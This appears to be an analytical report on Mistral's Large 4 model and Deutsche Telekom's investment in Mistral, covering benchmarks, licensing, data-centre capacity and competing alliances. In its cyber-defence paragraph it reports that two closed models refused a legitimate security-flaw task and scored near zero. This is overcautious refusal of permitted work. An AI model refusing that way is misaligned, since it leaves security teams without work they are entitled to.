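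Large 4 scored 48% on the Coding Agent Index as a whole, almost level with GLM-5.3 and second among open-weight models. It used 47% fewer tokens per task than GLM-5.3, an advantage for agents that run for hours. Mistral had reported a higher score, 49.8%, at the preview, which seems odd given the big improvement on Terminal-Bench since then. Artificial Analysis probably changed the index in between. The preview score was the average of three tests, one of which, DeepSWE, is no longer included in Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard*.

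Human judges give Mistral's coding claim better support. In a blind comparison by the data company Surge AI, they preferred Large 4's code to GLM-5.3's 64% of the time, to Kimi K3's also 64%, to DeepSeek's 56%, and to Claude Opus 5.5's only 22%. Mistral published these results itself and chose which rivals to include, but the margins over the Chinese models are much wider than on the automatic tests.

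Mistral also advertises Large 4 for cyber defence. It scored 51% on an Artificial Analysis index of finding and fixing security flaws, behind two Chinese open-weight models with 56% and 57% in Mistral's chart. The preview had the highest score of any model, 82%, on one part of that index, but Mistral acknowledges that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero there because they refused the task. That is still a good reason for a security team to use Large 4 if other models keep refusing its legitimate work.

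### Is it still the best open-weight model outside China?

Mistral said at the preview that Large 4 was well ahead of any open-weight model from the US or Europe. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, reported a similar claim at the release, along with Mistral's pitch to businesses that fear losing access to closed AI. The claim was well founded in October. Large 4 scored 41% on Terminal-Bench, compared with 6% for Meta's Muse Spark Open and 3% for Beam 1.0 from the American company Reflection AI.

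Since then Amazon has become a stronger competitor. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from Artificial Analysis scores that Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind the best closed models. By the same calculation, the best open-weight model overall, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind.

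Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 on the Intelligence Index in late October, 12 or 13 points below the leaders. If a three-month lag corresponds to 12 or 13 points, a six-month lag would correspond to about 25, which would put Ergo at around 34. This estimate is rough because models don't improve at an even pace, but it is well above Large 4's 26. Mistral's claim is therefore probably no longer true, although Large 4 is still likely to be the best open-weight model from Europe.

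The release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights also widened Large 4's gap to the best open-weight model from 6 points to 20. In mid-November, Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*. Both are closed models that came out after Mistral released Large 4's weights.

Mistral's documentation lists GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, alongside Mistral's own models. A customer with no objection to Chinese models may therefore be able to get a higher-scoring model through Mistral.

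### What the licence would mean for Telekom

Large 4 comes under a modified version of the MIT licence, a short, permissive licence common in open-source software. According to KIberblick, anyone may use, change, further train and pass on the model, including commercially. However, if a company or one of its affiliates runs a model-as-a-service business, the company needs a separate licence from Mistral for every commercial use of Large 4.

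A company runs a model-as-a-service business if outsiders can access the model over a network and largely control its inputs, configuration or training data. Using the model only to power particular features of a product doesn't count, and neither does passing requests to a model that someone else operates. The licence doesn't specify how freely customers must be able to write their own prompts before a product counts, so KIberblick advises developers of products that accept customers' prompts to ask Mistral first.

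Telekom would clearly need a separate licence if T-Systems hosted Large 4 and sold access to it. The rule also covers affiliates, so once any company in the group sold models as a service, another Telekom subsidiary might need Mistral's permission even to build Large 4 into an ordinary customer app, which most other firms could do freely.

Telekom has some ways around this. It could resell access to a copy that Mistral runs, but then the customer's data would go to Mistral's servers. A manufacturer could also rent computers from Telekom and install Large 4 itself, since a company may run the model for its own purposes. It is less clear whether T-Systems could install and maintain the model for that manufacturer, as many customers would presumably want.

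The stake alone does not give Telekom a licence to Mistral's models, and neither company has announced an agreement covering Large 4. Such an agreement would be a much stronger sign of a working partnership than the investment, since Telekom could hardly build a hosting business around Mistral's best model without one.

Telekom would face a similar negotiation over some rival models. Moonshot requires companies with group revenue above $20 million to sign a separate agreement for Kimi K3, and Telekom's revenue is far above that threshold. Mistral's rule has no revenue threshold, so it also affects small European hosting firms.

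Mistral's older and smaller models are easier to license. Mistral released Small 4, the model behind Telekom's Voice AI Notes, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone host it and charge for access (Mistral, 2026). Large 3, the predecessor of Large 4, has the same licence. Telekom can therefore start a hosting business with these models now and negotiate over Large 4 later.

### Mistral's business software

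Companies rarely buy a model alone. Mistral also sells Forge, for adapting models to a customer's data, and Studio, for deploying them. Its home page shows the logos of BMW, AXA and Ericsson, among others.

Studio's customers can build agents and workflows. A manufacturer could use either to check suppliers' invoices. In a workflow, the manufacturer's developers fix the order of the steps: the model reads the invoice and returns the amount and order number in a set format, ordinary software looks up the order, and an employee approves any difference. With an agent, the model chooses the next step. It might search old emails for an agreed discount or ask the supplier for a missing document.

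Agents can handle more unusual cases, but they have more chances to go wrong. For something as regular as invoices, a workflow is usually safer and cheaper. It also depends less on having the best model, because the developers have already done the planning.

### Which business tasks need the strongest model?

Short tasks whose results are easy to check usually don't need the strongest model. Voice AI Notes finds the tasks and appointments in a phone call, and the small business owner who made the call can spot a mistake immediately. Sorting incoming mail, translating routine letters and extracting figures from forms are also easy to check. A stronger model would make somewhat fewer errors, but often not enough to justify a higher price or sending the data elsewhere.

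When a company uses a model to search its documents, the rest of the system often matters as much as the model. If a technician asks about a machine from 1994 and the search software doesn't find the right maintenance report, even Claude Fable 5.2 can't answer reliably. Telekom and Mistral could gain more here from good integration than from a few extra points on an index.

Small errors add up over long tasks. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, and nothing corrects its mistakes, it will complete a 50-step task about 61% of the time. At 97% per step, it will complete the task only about 22% of the time. A difference that a user would barely notice in a chat can therefore make an agent too unreliable to use.

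A model with low fees can be more expensive to use for programming if more of its changes fail. Suppose a developer spends $40 worth of time checking each change a model proposes, and each attempt costs the same in fees as an average task on the Intelligence Index. With Large 4's 19.7% success rate on FrontierCode, each usable change would cost about $213. With Claude Opus 5.5's 46%, it would cost about $109, even though the fees are almost five times as high. If Large 4 did as well as DeepSeek did in Artificial Analysis' setup, its cost per usable change would fall to about $150, which is still more than Claude's.

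The gap is even wider in scientific work. On a test of research tasks that Artificial Analysis includes in its index, GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, and the best open-weight model available in October scored 13%. A drug company that wants an agent to analyse experiments autonomously should probably not choose Large 4, at least not without a lot of further training on the company's data.

Even the strongest models aren't ready to replace experts in such work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work. None of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Whichever model a company chose, it would still need experts to check the results.

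## What can Telekom contribute to the partnership?

Telekom can offer Mistral computing capacity in Germany, business and public customers, and staff who build AI models into working systems. Capacity is the hardest to supply. Telekom has sold out the first stage of its AI data centre in Munich, and the site will be full once the current expansion is finished. A hundred copies of Mistral Large 4 would need only about 400 chips, so a Mistral service could still fit there if Telekom set those chips aside. But Mistral has plenty of chips of its own, and probably has more need of Telekom's customers and T-Systems' integration work.

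### The Munich AI factory

The Munich AI factory is an underground data centre in the Tucherpark district, cooled with water from the nearby Eisbach stream. Telekom completed the project in six months with Nvidia and the data centre company Polarise, according to Euro Security's *Germany’s first AI factory for industry goes into operation in Munich* (2026). The first stage cost about €1 billion and opened in February 2026. Telekom sells the capacity as the Industrial AI Cloud.

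In November 2025 Deutsche Telekom said it was installing more than 1,000 servers with up to 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips in a data centre. Some are DGX B200 systems, which each link eight powerful B200 chips and suit training and running large language models. The others are RTX PRO servers, whose cheaper cards suit simulation, graphics and smaller models better. Telekom did not say how many of each it had bought. It expected the data centre to add about 50% to Germany's AI computing power, but heise's *Telekom data center to boost German AI performance by half* estimated the site's power supply at 15 to 20 megawatts and counted it among the smaller AI data centres then planned in the country.

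Bernhard's *Ausverkauft* lists Siemens, Daimler Truck, the chemical park operator Currenta, the robotics companies Agile Robots and Wandelbots, the simulation company PhysicsX and the legal AI company Noxtua among the users. T-Systems chief Ferri Abolhassan said that testing new vehicle functions used to take Daimler Truck seven days and now takes less than one.

Soofi, the German project to build an open language model, also trains there. Deutsche Telekom reserved about 130 DGX B200 systems for it from March 2026. These contain over 1,000 chips, roughly a tenth of the first stage. Six research institutions and two start-ups are working on a model with around 100 billion parameters to replace an earlier one with 7 billion. The Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs funds the project.

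In early September customers were using just over 60% of the site, according to *Deutsche Telekom-Aktie* (2026). Two months later Abolhassan said, "We are sold out." Telekom may have signed several large customers in between, or he may have been counting chips that customers had reserved but not yet used. Either way, Telekom can't promise those chips to Mistral.

### What the expansion adds

On 9 November Telekom's chief executive, Tim Höttges, announced that the company would spend nearly €250 million more in Munich. This will double the number of chips and raise the site's power to 20 megawatts. The new chips are B300s, a newer Nvidia generation. The digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said that chips from the Dresden start-up Sparxity would follow at some point, according to the Bayerische Staatszeitung. Telekom did not disclose how many B300s it had ordered or when they would arrive.

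The expansion is unlikely to add 10,000 chips. At that number, €250 million would come to €25,000 per chip, including servers and cabling, while Mistral borrowed about $60,000 per chip for its site outside Paris. A server with eight B200s or B300s draws up to about 14 kilowatts, so 10,000 more chips would need up to about 17.5 megawatts, almost the whole supply of the enlarged site. Telekom may be counting only the larger chips when it speaks of doubling, in which case the expansion probably adds a few thousand.

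Höttges said the Tucherpark would be full after the expansion and that Telekom was already planning a third step. He seems to have meant that the building would have no space left, so some of the new chips may still be unsold. But there will be competition for them. Abolhassan said he had enough interested customers to fill six or seven more floors. The present server rooms take up two floors, so at the same density the additional floors would draw 60 or 70 megawatts. These customers haven't signed anything, and many may drop out when they see the price.

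### How many chips would a Mistral service need?

The compressed version of Mistral Large 4 stores most of its 1.05 trillion parameters at 4 bits, or half a byte, each:

1.05 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 525 billion bytes, or 525 gigabytes

The actual memory requirement is higher, because some parameters stay at higher precision and decoding the compressed ones requires extra numbers. Unsloth's guide to running Mistral Large 4 recommends about 630 gigabytes of memory for a 4-bit version, and more for long texts.

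A B200 has 192 gigabytes of memory, according to Thunder Compute, a company that rents out chips. Large 4 takes up 630 gigabytes, so it needs at least four B200s, which leave 138 gigabytes free. The model needs this space to keep track of each user's text, and the space fills up as texts get longer or more people use the model at once. Four B300s, with 288 gigabytes each, would leave 522 gigabytes free, almost four times as much. The new chips in Munich would therefore suit Large 4 much better than the old ones.

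Compression may also reduce performance on long documents. For the previous model, Mistral Large 3, vLLM's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* recommends the 4-bit version on four B200s only for texts of under 64,000 tokens, because performance fell on longer ones. If the same is true of Large 4, a law firm or an engineering department might prefer the 8-bit version, which needs twice as many chips.

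The table shows what a hundred copies of each version would require. It assumes B200 chips, whole copies that don't share memory, and a first stage of 10,000 chips. The last column understates the difficulty because an unknown number of those 10,000 are the smaller RTX PRO cards.

| Model version | Memory per copy | Chips per copy | Chips for 100 copies | Share of the first stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
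| Mistral Small 4, 8-bit | about 111 GB | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| Mistral Large 4, 4-bit | about 630 GB | 4 | 400 | 4% |
| Mistral Large 4, 8-bit | about 1,200 GB | 8 | 800 | 8% |

How many people this would serve depends on how they use it. Suppose each 4-bit copy of Large 4 can answer 30 requests at once at a comfortable reading speed. A hundred copies could then handle 3,000 requests at a time. If one office worker in fifty is waiting for an answer at the busiest moment, that is enough for 150,000 workers. But coding agents can run continuously for hours, so 1,500 programmers running two agents each would use up the same capacity. These are rough assumptions, and a well-run service could probably do better.

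Four hundred chips is less than half of what Soofi has reserved. Telekom could find that many for Mistral, perhaps from the new B300s or when Soofi finishes its training. It could also start with a smaller model, such as Small 4. Abolhassan said that customers mainly want the Blackwell chips and that "the cards of the other class", presumably the RTX PRO cards, are harder to sell. Each of those cards has 96 gigabytes of memory. Small 4 would need roughly 60 gigabytes when compressed to 4 bits, so one card could run a copy.

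Mistral used 3,800 chips to train Large 4, and its next model will probably need more. Telekom would have to move out a large share of its existing customers to make room for that training.

### Where else could it run?

Mistral's own data centres are the obvious alternative to Telekom's chips. Mistral trained Large 4 in them, as Franzen reported, and its bank loan for the site outside Paris covers 13,800 chips, more than the first stage in Munich. A German manufacturer that only needs its data to stay in the EU could use that site. Telekom's chips are more useful for customers that insist on a German location or already have a contract with Telekom.

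Some customers could also run the model on their own premises. One server with eight B300s would hold two 4-bit copies of Large 4, enough for a fairly large factory. T-Systems could supply and maintain the server, though the doubts about Mistral's licence apply here too.

Telekom also runs a general cloud, T Cloud Public, which it offers to public administration. Two shared government platforms, the Deutschlandplattform and the health platform MEDI:CUS, already run on it, as Deutsche Telekom (2026) announced in May. A Mistral system needs a lot of ordinary computing for databases, search and user accounts. Telekom could run this in its general cloud and use the scarce AI chips only for the model.

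### Telekom's customers

Abolhassan thinks the hard part of running an AI data centre is selling its capacity. He said in Munich that money, land and even electricity are available, but everyone who offers them asks whether Telekom can earn the money back and keep the machines in use. "That is sales work", he said, and pointed to Telekom's long experience with business customers.

Chips cost almost as much when they stand idle as when they work. If a chip costs $3 an hour to own and run, each hour of use costs $3.33 when customers use it 90% of the time and $10 when they use it 30% of the time. Mistral is buying chips on a large scale, so a partner that brings steady demand would be valuable even if it brought no computers.

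Telekom has contacts in most of German industry. In June it won a large order from Volkswagen for a cloud-based platform, according to *Paukenschlag am Freitag* (2026). In the same month T-Systems began working with SupplyOn, an online network that manufacturers use to deal with their suppliers. It connects 140,000 industrial companies, according to WebWire's *T-Systems and SupplyOn Bring AI to Europe’s Supply Chains*. A successful Mistral product on such a network could reach more firms than Mistral's own sales staff could visit in years.

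Not all of Telekom's AI customers are likely buyers, though. Siemens and PhysicsX mainly want to simulate machines, and Agile Robots wants to train robots. For this work, they need chips and have little use for a chatbot. Volkswagen and other very large companies can negotiate with Mistral directly, as BMW and Airbus presumably did. Telekom can help most with mid-sized companies and public offices, which are too numerous and too small for Mistral to serve one by one.

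Abolhassan said these smaller firms need advice because it is "not so easy" to build an industrial application from a foundation model (a large general model such as Mistral's). Telekom wants to guide them through the process. But he also said the Munich factory offers 40 models. An honest adviser will sometimes recommend another developer's model, and Telekom earns hosting and consulting fees whichever model the customer picks. Without a sales commitment, Mistral can't be sure how often Telekom will recommend its models.

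### What does T-Systems do with a downloaded model?

Suppose a district building office wants an AI system to check whether planning applications are complete. The office could download Mistral Small 4 in an afternoon, but the model file can't check applications on its own. T-Systems would install the model on suitable servers, along with software that receives requests and divides the chips' time among users. It would then connect the model to the office's records, set each clerk's access rights, and convert scanned forms and plans into text the model can read.

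T-Systems would then have to test whether the system works. The office could choose 300 old applications for which its clerks already know what was missing. If 100 of them lacked a document and the system spotted 92, the office would have to decide whether overlooking eight was acceptable or whether a clerk should still check every file. T-Systems might improve the result by rewriting the instructions, letting the model search the state's building rules, or training it further on old cases. It would also have to test for false alarms, since clerks soon ignore a system that keeps flagging documents as missing when applicants have already sent them.

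The model's results should appear in the specialist software that clerks already use, because few people will keep copying text into a separate window. After the launch, someone has to install security updates, keep records of what the system did, answer staff questions and repeat the tests whenever the model changes. This work goes on for years and can easily cost more than the model.

T-Systems already sells this kind of package for other software. Langkamp, writing for Telekom about its partnership with the American software company ServiceNow, quotes Abolhassan as saying that customers get advice, installation, licences, hosting and operation from one supplier. This is convenient for a small firm, which has one company to call when something breaks. It also makes the firm more dependent on Telekom, even if the model is open-weight and the firm could in theory take it elsewhere.

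In industry, the system often has to take actions as well as read documents. The SupplyOn agents help purchasing staff choose suppliers, compare bids and prepare decisions, and all the AI processing is done in Munich, according to Deutsche Telekom's *T-Systems and SupplyOn Bring AI to Europe’s Supply Chains*. Such an agent needs access to prices and contracts, and the integrator has to limit what it can do, for example by letting it draft an order but requiring a person to send it. In September T-Systems also introduced platforms on which companies can connect their AI agents and control what the agents cost.

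T-Systems has more people who know German administrative software than Mistral does, and it can maintain a system long after installation. Other IT companies have the same skills, however, and one of them shares Telekom's biggest public AI contract.

### Does Mistral have a part in the federal AI platform?

In May 2026 the Federal Ministry for Digitalization and State Modernization awarded a contract for a platform on which federal, state and local authorities can build and run AI applications. T-Systems' *Sovereign AI platform for the German federal government* (2026) says that Telekom and the software company SAP won it as "the top-ranked bidder". Google and the German IT company adesso had challenged the procurement but withdrew their complaints. No one has announced a role for Mistral.

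In *KI-Cloud und GovTech*, Cornelißen (2026) reports from the EU procurement notices that the ministry chose SVA, another German IT services company, alongside T-Systems from six bids. The ministry can spend up to €249.6 million before tax under the contract, over up to four years. If it spent the full amount evenly over four years and split it equally between the two companies, T-Systems would receive about €31 million a year, some of which would presumably go to SAP.

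The notices name only the two winners and list subcontractors as "not yet known", so Mistral could still join later. According to RCR Wireless' *Deutsche Telekom launches industrial AI factory in Munich*, T-Systems provides the infrastructure and platform in its work with SAP, and SAP supplies the business applications and AI software. Mistral could most easily join as a supplier of models.

One of the first applications will be KIPITZ, an assistant that helps federal employees summarise, translate and search documents. According to the OECD's *AI Plattform "KIPITZ"* (2025), the federal government's IT centre, ITZBund, built it from open-source components, and civil servants from different ministries can use it to try out language models. T-Systems says KIPITZ will run on Telekom's infrastructure. Yet iGuRu's *Germany's own cloud for its own AI* reports that SVA already manages KIPITZ and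 will continue to work on it, with its own infrastructure partner. The two winners may divide the work, but it is unclear how.

KIPITZ is an opportunity for Mistral because the federal administration mostly uses open models from outside Europe, such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, according to heise's *Invisible Revolution*. The government often talks about sovereignty, so it might like a French replacement. It could already install Mistral's Small 4 or Large 3 without a deal between Telekom and Mistral, but Mistral would earn nothing unless the government also paid for support or further training.

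Telekom's role in government projects has also drawn criticism. Wildberger wants Telekom to build the Deutschland-App, part of his plan to digitise public services quickly. *Vieles unklar bei der Deutschland-App* (Menhard, 2026) reports that the government's answer to questions from members of parliament showed it had no overview of exactly what Telekom was doing. Mistral could face similar questions if it supplied public offices through Telekom, especially because the German state is Telekom's largest shareholder.

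### Would an EU gigafactory solve the shortage?

The EU plans to support several "gigafactories", AI data centres much larger than the one in Munich. Deutsche Telekom has kept the Munich site separate from this programme. Höttges said that a Telekom gigafactory would preferably be in Bavaria and could have more than 100 megawatts of power, at least five times as much as the expanded Tucherpark. Such a site could easily host a large Mistral service and might even be large enough to train Mistral's models. But Telekom has not decided to build one, and Höttges gave no timetable.

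Höttges was "somewhat disappointed" with the EU's tender. He said the original plan had been for utilisation of 30 to 35%, but this applied only to the computing part, so the most Telekom could achieve was 10 to 15%. Operators would also have to reserve 60% of their capacity for public bodies. He said his investors could not finance a project on those terms.

Bernhard does not explain how the two percentages fit together. An operator that reserves 60% of its capacity for public bodies can still sell the other 40%, so total use could exceed 15%. Höttges probably meant that public bodies would commit to paying for only 10 to 15% of the capacity. If so, a 100-megawatt site would have to reserve 60 megawatts for them with guaranteed payment for only 10 to 15, and the other 45 to 50 could go unused. Even if Telekom sold the remaining 40 megawatts to companies, it would have to recover its costs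 from 50 to 55% of the site, and each hour of computing would cost about twice as much as at a fully used site.

This explains why Höttges worries about empty machines while Abolhassan has customers waiting. Telekom could not sell them the reserved capacity. The rule spares public researchers from competing with large companies for the same chips. The EU could keep the reservation and pay for unused hours, or let operators sell them at short notice.

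Höttges also has a reason to make the terms sound bad while he might still improve them. He said that Germany badly needs a gigafactory but Telekom does not, and that Telekom wants one if it can make money from it. Mistral should therefore not count on Telekom for much new capacity soon.

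## Why Mistral, when Telekom also works with OpenAI?

Telekom uses OpenAI's technology mainly for its own staff, its network and its phone customers. Mistral can supply a model that T-Systems can run in Germany, for companies and public bodies that don't want to send their data to an American supplier. Telekom would only need a licence for that, so this use doesn't explain why it bought shares. Telekom is probably preparing to sell Mistral's products, as it already sells those of n8n, another company in its portfolio. The Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl, is pursuing the same customers with the Canadian company Cohere and has committed five times as much money.

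### What Telekom does with OpenAI

In December 2025 Telekom and OpenAI announced a multi-year collaboration. According to Fulde, they would design new AI products for Telekom's customers, and Telekom would use OpenAI's tools in customer service and network operations. It would also offer ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's chat assistant for businesses, throughout the company. Telekom got access to a model in alpha, an early stage of testing. Abdurazak Mudesir, the board member for product and technology, called it "not a typical vendor relationship", but in the announcement neither company mentioned buying shares in the other.

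In July 2026 OpenAI reported that more than 50,000 people a month were using ChatGPT and its programming tools at Telekom. If they are all employees, that is about a quarter of Telekom's workforce of roughly 200,000. OpenAI also reported that use of AI tools had risen by 546% since the start of the year, to about six and a half times the earlier level. This growth is less impressive than it looks, because many employees had probably only just got access in January. Still, the work has clearly gone beyond trials. De Looper (2026) reported in *Deutsche Telekom scales OpenAI across its network* that the technology was in regular use in live calls, network automation, customer care and internal tools.

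OpenAI published its figures in a customer success story, a form of advertising. TeleSemana's *Deutsche Telekom y OpenAI anticipan el siguiente gran cambio de las telecomunicaciones* (2026) observed that OpenAI's earlier stories were mostly about saving time on particular tasks, while this one was about rebuilding a whole company around AI. Jonathan Abrahamson, Telekom's chief product and digital officer, said in the story that the aim was to redesign the work itself. The further Telekom goes with this, the harder it will be to replace OpenAI, which is a good reason to keep other suppliers.

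Telekom already uses several AI suppliers, even for phone calls. At the Mobile World Congress trade fair, it presented the Magenta AI Call Assistant, which translates and summarises calls without an app. Telekom built the assistant with the speech company ElevenLabs, according to Fulde (2026) in *Deutsche Telekom reimagines phone calls with AI embedded in the network*. OpenAI describes very similar features and credits them to "OpenAI and other companies". Voice AI Notes, the call summary service for small businesses, uses a Mistral model. Customers of the Munich AI factory can choose among 40 models, according to Abolhassan.

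OpenAI's leading models are closed, so T-Systems can't install them in Munich or in a customer's own server room. It could install Chinese open-weight models, some of which score higher than Mistral's. However, *Cohere's European push highlights the rise of AI's middle powers* (Goldman, 2026) reports concerns outside China that these models favour views the Chinese government approves of, on subjects from history to medicine. A German ministry would find it hard to defend using a model with that bias.

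Aleph Alpha, the best-known German developer, was already close to Schwarz, a competitor of Telekom. Schwarz led Aleph Alpha's funding round of more than $500 million in 2023, according to Milbank (2023), a law firm that advised one of the investors. If Telekom wanted an established European developer of large language models, it had few choices besides Mistral.

### How T.Capital differs from an ordinary venture fund

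An ordinary venture fund raises money from outside investors such as pension funds, buys shares in young companies and tries to sell the shares at a profit, typically within about ten years. Its managers usually keep around a fifth of the profit, so they choose companies mainly for the expected return.

A corporate venture fund invests the money of one large company, which usually wants more than a financial return. The company may find a useful supplier early, sell the start-up's product to its own customers, or learn where a technology is heading before its competitors do. T.Capital, Telekom's venture arm, works this way. DTCP, an investment firm that grew out of Telekom, says T.Capital invests in companies "critical to Deutsche Telekom’s growth and innovation goals". Founders get access to Telekom's infrastructure, joint sales opportunities and contacts, according to Decagon (2025), an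 American company T.Capital invested in.

These aims can conflict. The fund might overpay for a company because a Telekom department likes its product, or the department might accept a poor product because the fund owns shares. A start-up may also worry that its investor's competitors will stop buying from it. Telekom owns less than 0.5% of Mistral, so Orange and Vodafone have little reason to avoid buying from Mistral.

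T.Capital managed more than €2.3 billion in November 2025, presumably including the €2 billion T.Capital Tech Fund. Its venture team normally makes a first investment of €1 million to €15 million in a company. The Mistral purchase is almost seven times the top of that range, so it belongs with T.Capital's larger, later-stage investments. It equals 5% of the Tech Fund, or 4.3% of everything T.Capital managed.

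Several of T.Capital's other holdings already do business with Telekom or plan to. The table draws on company announcements and four pages from the trade publication TelcoTitans: *All T.Capital articles*, *DT adds security and AI scaleups to investment stable*, *DT rewards another AI supplier with VC injection* and *DT backs AI image generation specialist Black Forest Labs*.

| Holding | Product | Business with Telekom |
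|---|---|---|
| n8n | software for automating office work | Telekom sells licences, installation and training |
| ElevenLabs | synthetic speech | helped build the Magenta AI Call Assistant |
| Decagon | AI agents for customer service | pilot announced with the investment |
| Lovable | software for building apps | already a supplier when T.Capital invested |
| Quantum Systems | surveillance drones | joint products planned |
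| Nscale | AI data centres | possible supplier or partner for T-Systems |
| Black Forest Labs | image generation | unclear, perhaps internal use |

T.Capital also owns shares in Perplexity, an AI search company that competes with ChatGPT. Telekom is evidently willing to invest in a rival of one of its main partners.

### What followed the earlier deals

Telekom's stake in the drone maker Quantum Systems did not stop it from turning to another company for related work. Telekom announced the investment together with a partnership. Leigers wrote that the money would go in particular towards developing and selling further commercial uses of the drones, with a focus on protecting critical infrastructure. Neither company seems to have published results from this work. TelcoTitans reported that Telekom later agreed with the arms manufacturer Rheinmetall to build a defensive "shield" for telecoms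 networks and other infrastructure.

The Decagon investment also came with a commercial agreement, made in November 2025, for Telekom to try out Decagon's agents, which answer customers by chat, email and phone. Ten months later Kartik Sheth, Telekom's AI chief, said that AI agents were replacing its phone menus and that the share of calls handled without a human was rising every month (Dina, 2026, *'It's goosebumps'*). It is unclear how many of these agents are Decagon's. Telekom may have extended the pilot, or learned from it and used another supplier.

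The best precedent for Mistral is n8n. In 2025 Telekom and n8n agreed to develop AI agents for Telekom's business customer division, and T.Capital had invested in n8n by November. In June 2026 Telekom began selling n8n licences with installation and training to mid-sized firms, according to Telecompaper's *Deutsche Telekom offers n8n licences, implementation and training to mid-sized firms*. Telekom went from user and shareholder to reseller in about seven months.

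Mistral has followed a similar path to n8n so far. Telekom announced a product with a Mistral model in September 2026, and the stake became public in November. At the same pace, Telekom would start selling Mistral's software around the middle of 2027. It could take longer, because n8n's software runs on ordinary servers, while Mistral Large 4 needs scarce AI chips and a separate licence.

### Is the stake a hedge, a sales deal or a financial investment?

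Telekom has good reason to work with Mistral as well as OpenAI, because this keeps it from relying on a single AI supplier. If OpenAI raised its prices or withdrew a model that Telekom's services depend on, Telekom could move some of the work to Mistral. But this protection comes from supply contracts and downloaded models, which don't require owning shares, so it is a weak reason to invest €100 million in Mistral. Telekom also didn't need shares to learn about new technology early, since OpenAI gave it access to an unreleased model under a commercial agreement.

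A better explanation is that Telekom is preparing a sales agreement with Mistral. Telekom expects its AI revenue from corporate clients outside the US to grow from about €250 million in 2026 to about €800 million in 2030, according to Telecompaper's *Deutsche Telekom targets EUR 800 mln in AI revenues outside US*. To grow that fast, about 34% a year, Telekom wants to help companies use AI for sensitive tasks while they keep control of their data and operations, which is very similar to Mistral's sales pitch. It is also developing a platform on which smaller firms can automate recurring tasks, and it needs models for that.

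Suppose systems built on Mistral's models supplied a tenth of the additional €550 million, and Telekom kept 20% of that as profit. Telekom would then earn €11 million a year, or 11% of what it paid for the shares, regardless of the share price.

Telekom could earn the same €11 million under a simple licence, though. The investment may make Mistral's management more receptive to Telekom in negotiations, but it is hard to say what that is worth. The companies also announced less than Telekom did with Quantum Systems or Decagon, so they probably still have to agree on the main terms.

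The stake could also be seen as mainly a financial investment. Maneesh Sharma, a partner at the fund, mostly presented it that way, and Telekom bought in without any announced commercial terms. T.Capital's holdings can become valuable. TelcoTitans noted that Nscale, a British data centre company, raised $2 billion and then filed for a listing in New York at a reported target valuation of $30 billion, but also that investors were becoming more cautious about such companies.

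But the return would matter far more to the fund than to Telekom. If the stake tripled in value, the €200 million gain would equal a tenth of the Tech Fund but less than 0.2% of Telekom's annual revenue. Telekom also had Abolhassan, the head of T-Systems, explain the purchase, which suggests that it plans to sell products or services.

The fund's managers and T-Systems probably had different reasons, since the managers needed to believe that Mistral's shares would rise and T-Systems needed models for its customers. Given these reasons and the n8n precedent, the stake's most likely purpose is a sales agreement that is still being prepared. If Telekom still has no joint product with Mistral for larger companies by the end of 2027, the explanation that it invested for financial return will look much stronger.

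### The Schwarz Group and Cohere

The Schwarz Group owns the Lidl and Kaufland supermarkets, and its IT division, Schwarz Digits, has built the group's own cloud, STACKIT. The group's AI partner, Cohere, is a Toronto company founded in 2019. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, co-wrote the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Cohere sells only to companies and governments, and its models can run in a private cloud, on a customer's own computers or on a network with no outside connection.

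On 29 October 2026, three weeks before the Telekom news, Cohere announced a Series E led by Schwarz. The German news agency dpa-AFX first wrote in a headline that Schwarz was investing "billions". It then changed this to "big" because the investors' individual shares had not been disclosed, according to the correction carried by BÖRSE ONLINE.

The best public figure for Schwarz's investment is €500 million, or about $600 million, which Schwarz Digits' *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026) announced in April as a commitment to the coming round. Dina's *'Frontier fatalism'* (2026) repeats Bloomberg's report of the $600 million and gives no further sum from Schwarz. Schwarz leads the round, but the Canadian government may invest almost twice as much, up to $1.14 billion.

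Cohere (2026) described the funding round as an initial close with a target of 7 billion Canadian dollars (about €4.7 billion), although some German reports called it complete. Cohere would not say how much investors had already committed, but its finance chief told Bloomberg that the first close included "most of it".

The reported valuation of 20.5 billion US dollars excludes the new money. Adding the full round of up to 5 billion US dollars gives 25.5 billion, which matches the other reported figure, 35.7 billion Canadian dollars, at the exchange rate implied by the round. The post-money valuation would be about €23.9 billion, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Schwarz-Gruppe investiert groß in KI-Start-up Cohere*, slightly more than Mistral's.

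Aleph Alpha is the German part of the alliance. It announced in April that it planned to join forces with Cohere, and the two signed a merger agreement on 16 September, subject to regulatory approval (Potter, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal*). They don't appear to have announced the merger's completion. The combined company will keep the Cohere name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin (Soltys, 2026, *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*). Aleph Alpha's Heidelberg base will remain a central research site. The dpa report calls the merger a takeover in all but name, which seems fair, since Cohere's name and chief executive both stay.

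For German customers, Aleph Alpha's contacts may matter more than its models. The company has worked with public authorities for years, while Cohere is much better known in North America. Cohere names Bell Canada, the banks RBC and TD, and Fujitsu among its 300 customers.

STACKIT is central to Schwarz's plans. In April, Schwarz Digits called it the "technical backbone" of the alliance, and in October its co-chief executive Christian Müller said the goal was to build Cohere's models directly into STACKIT. Telekom and Mistral have not named any data centre or cloud for their joint work, although Telekom has suitable ones.

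### Which customers do both alliances want?

Schwarz Digits lists the public sector, finance, defence, energy, manufacturing, telecommunications and health care as targets. Telekom and Mistral are targeting industry, regulated sectors and public institutions in Germany, so apart from telecommunications, their targets are nearly the same as those of Schwarz Digits.

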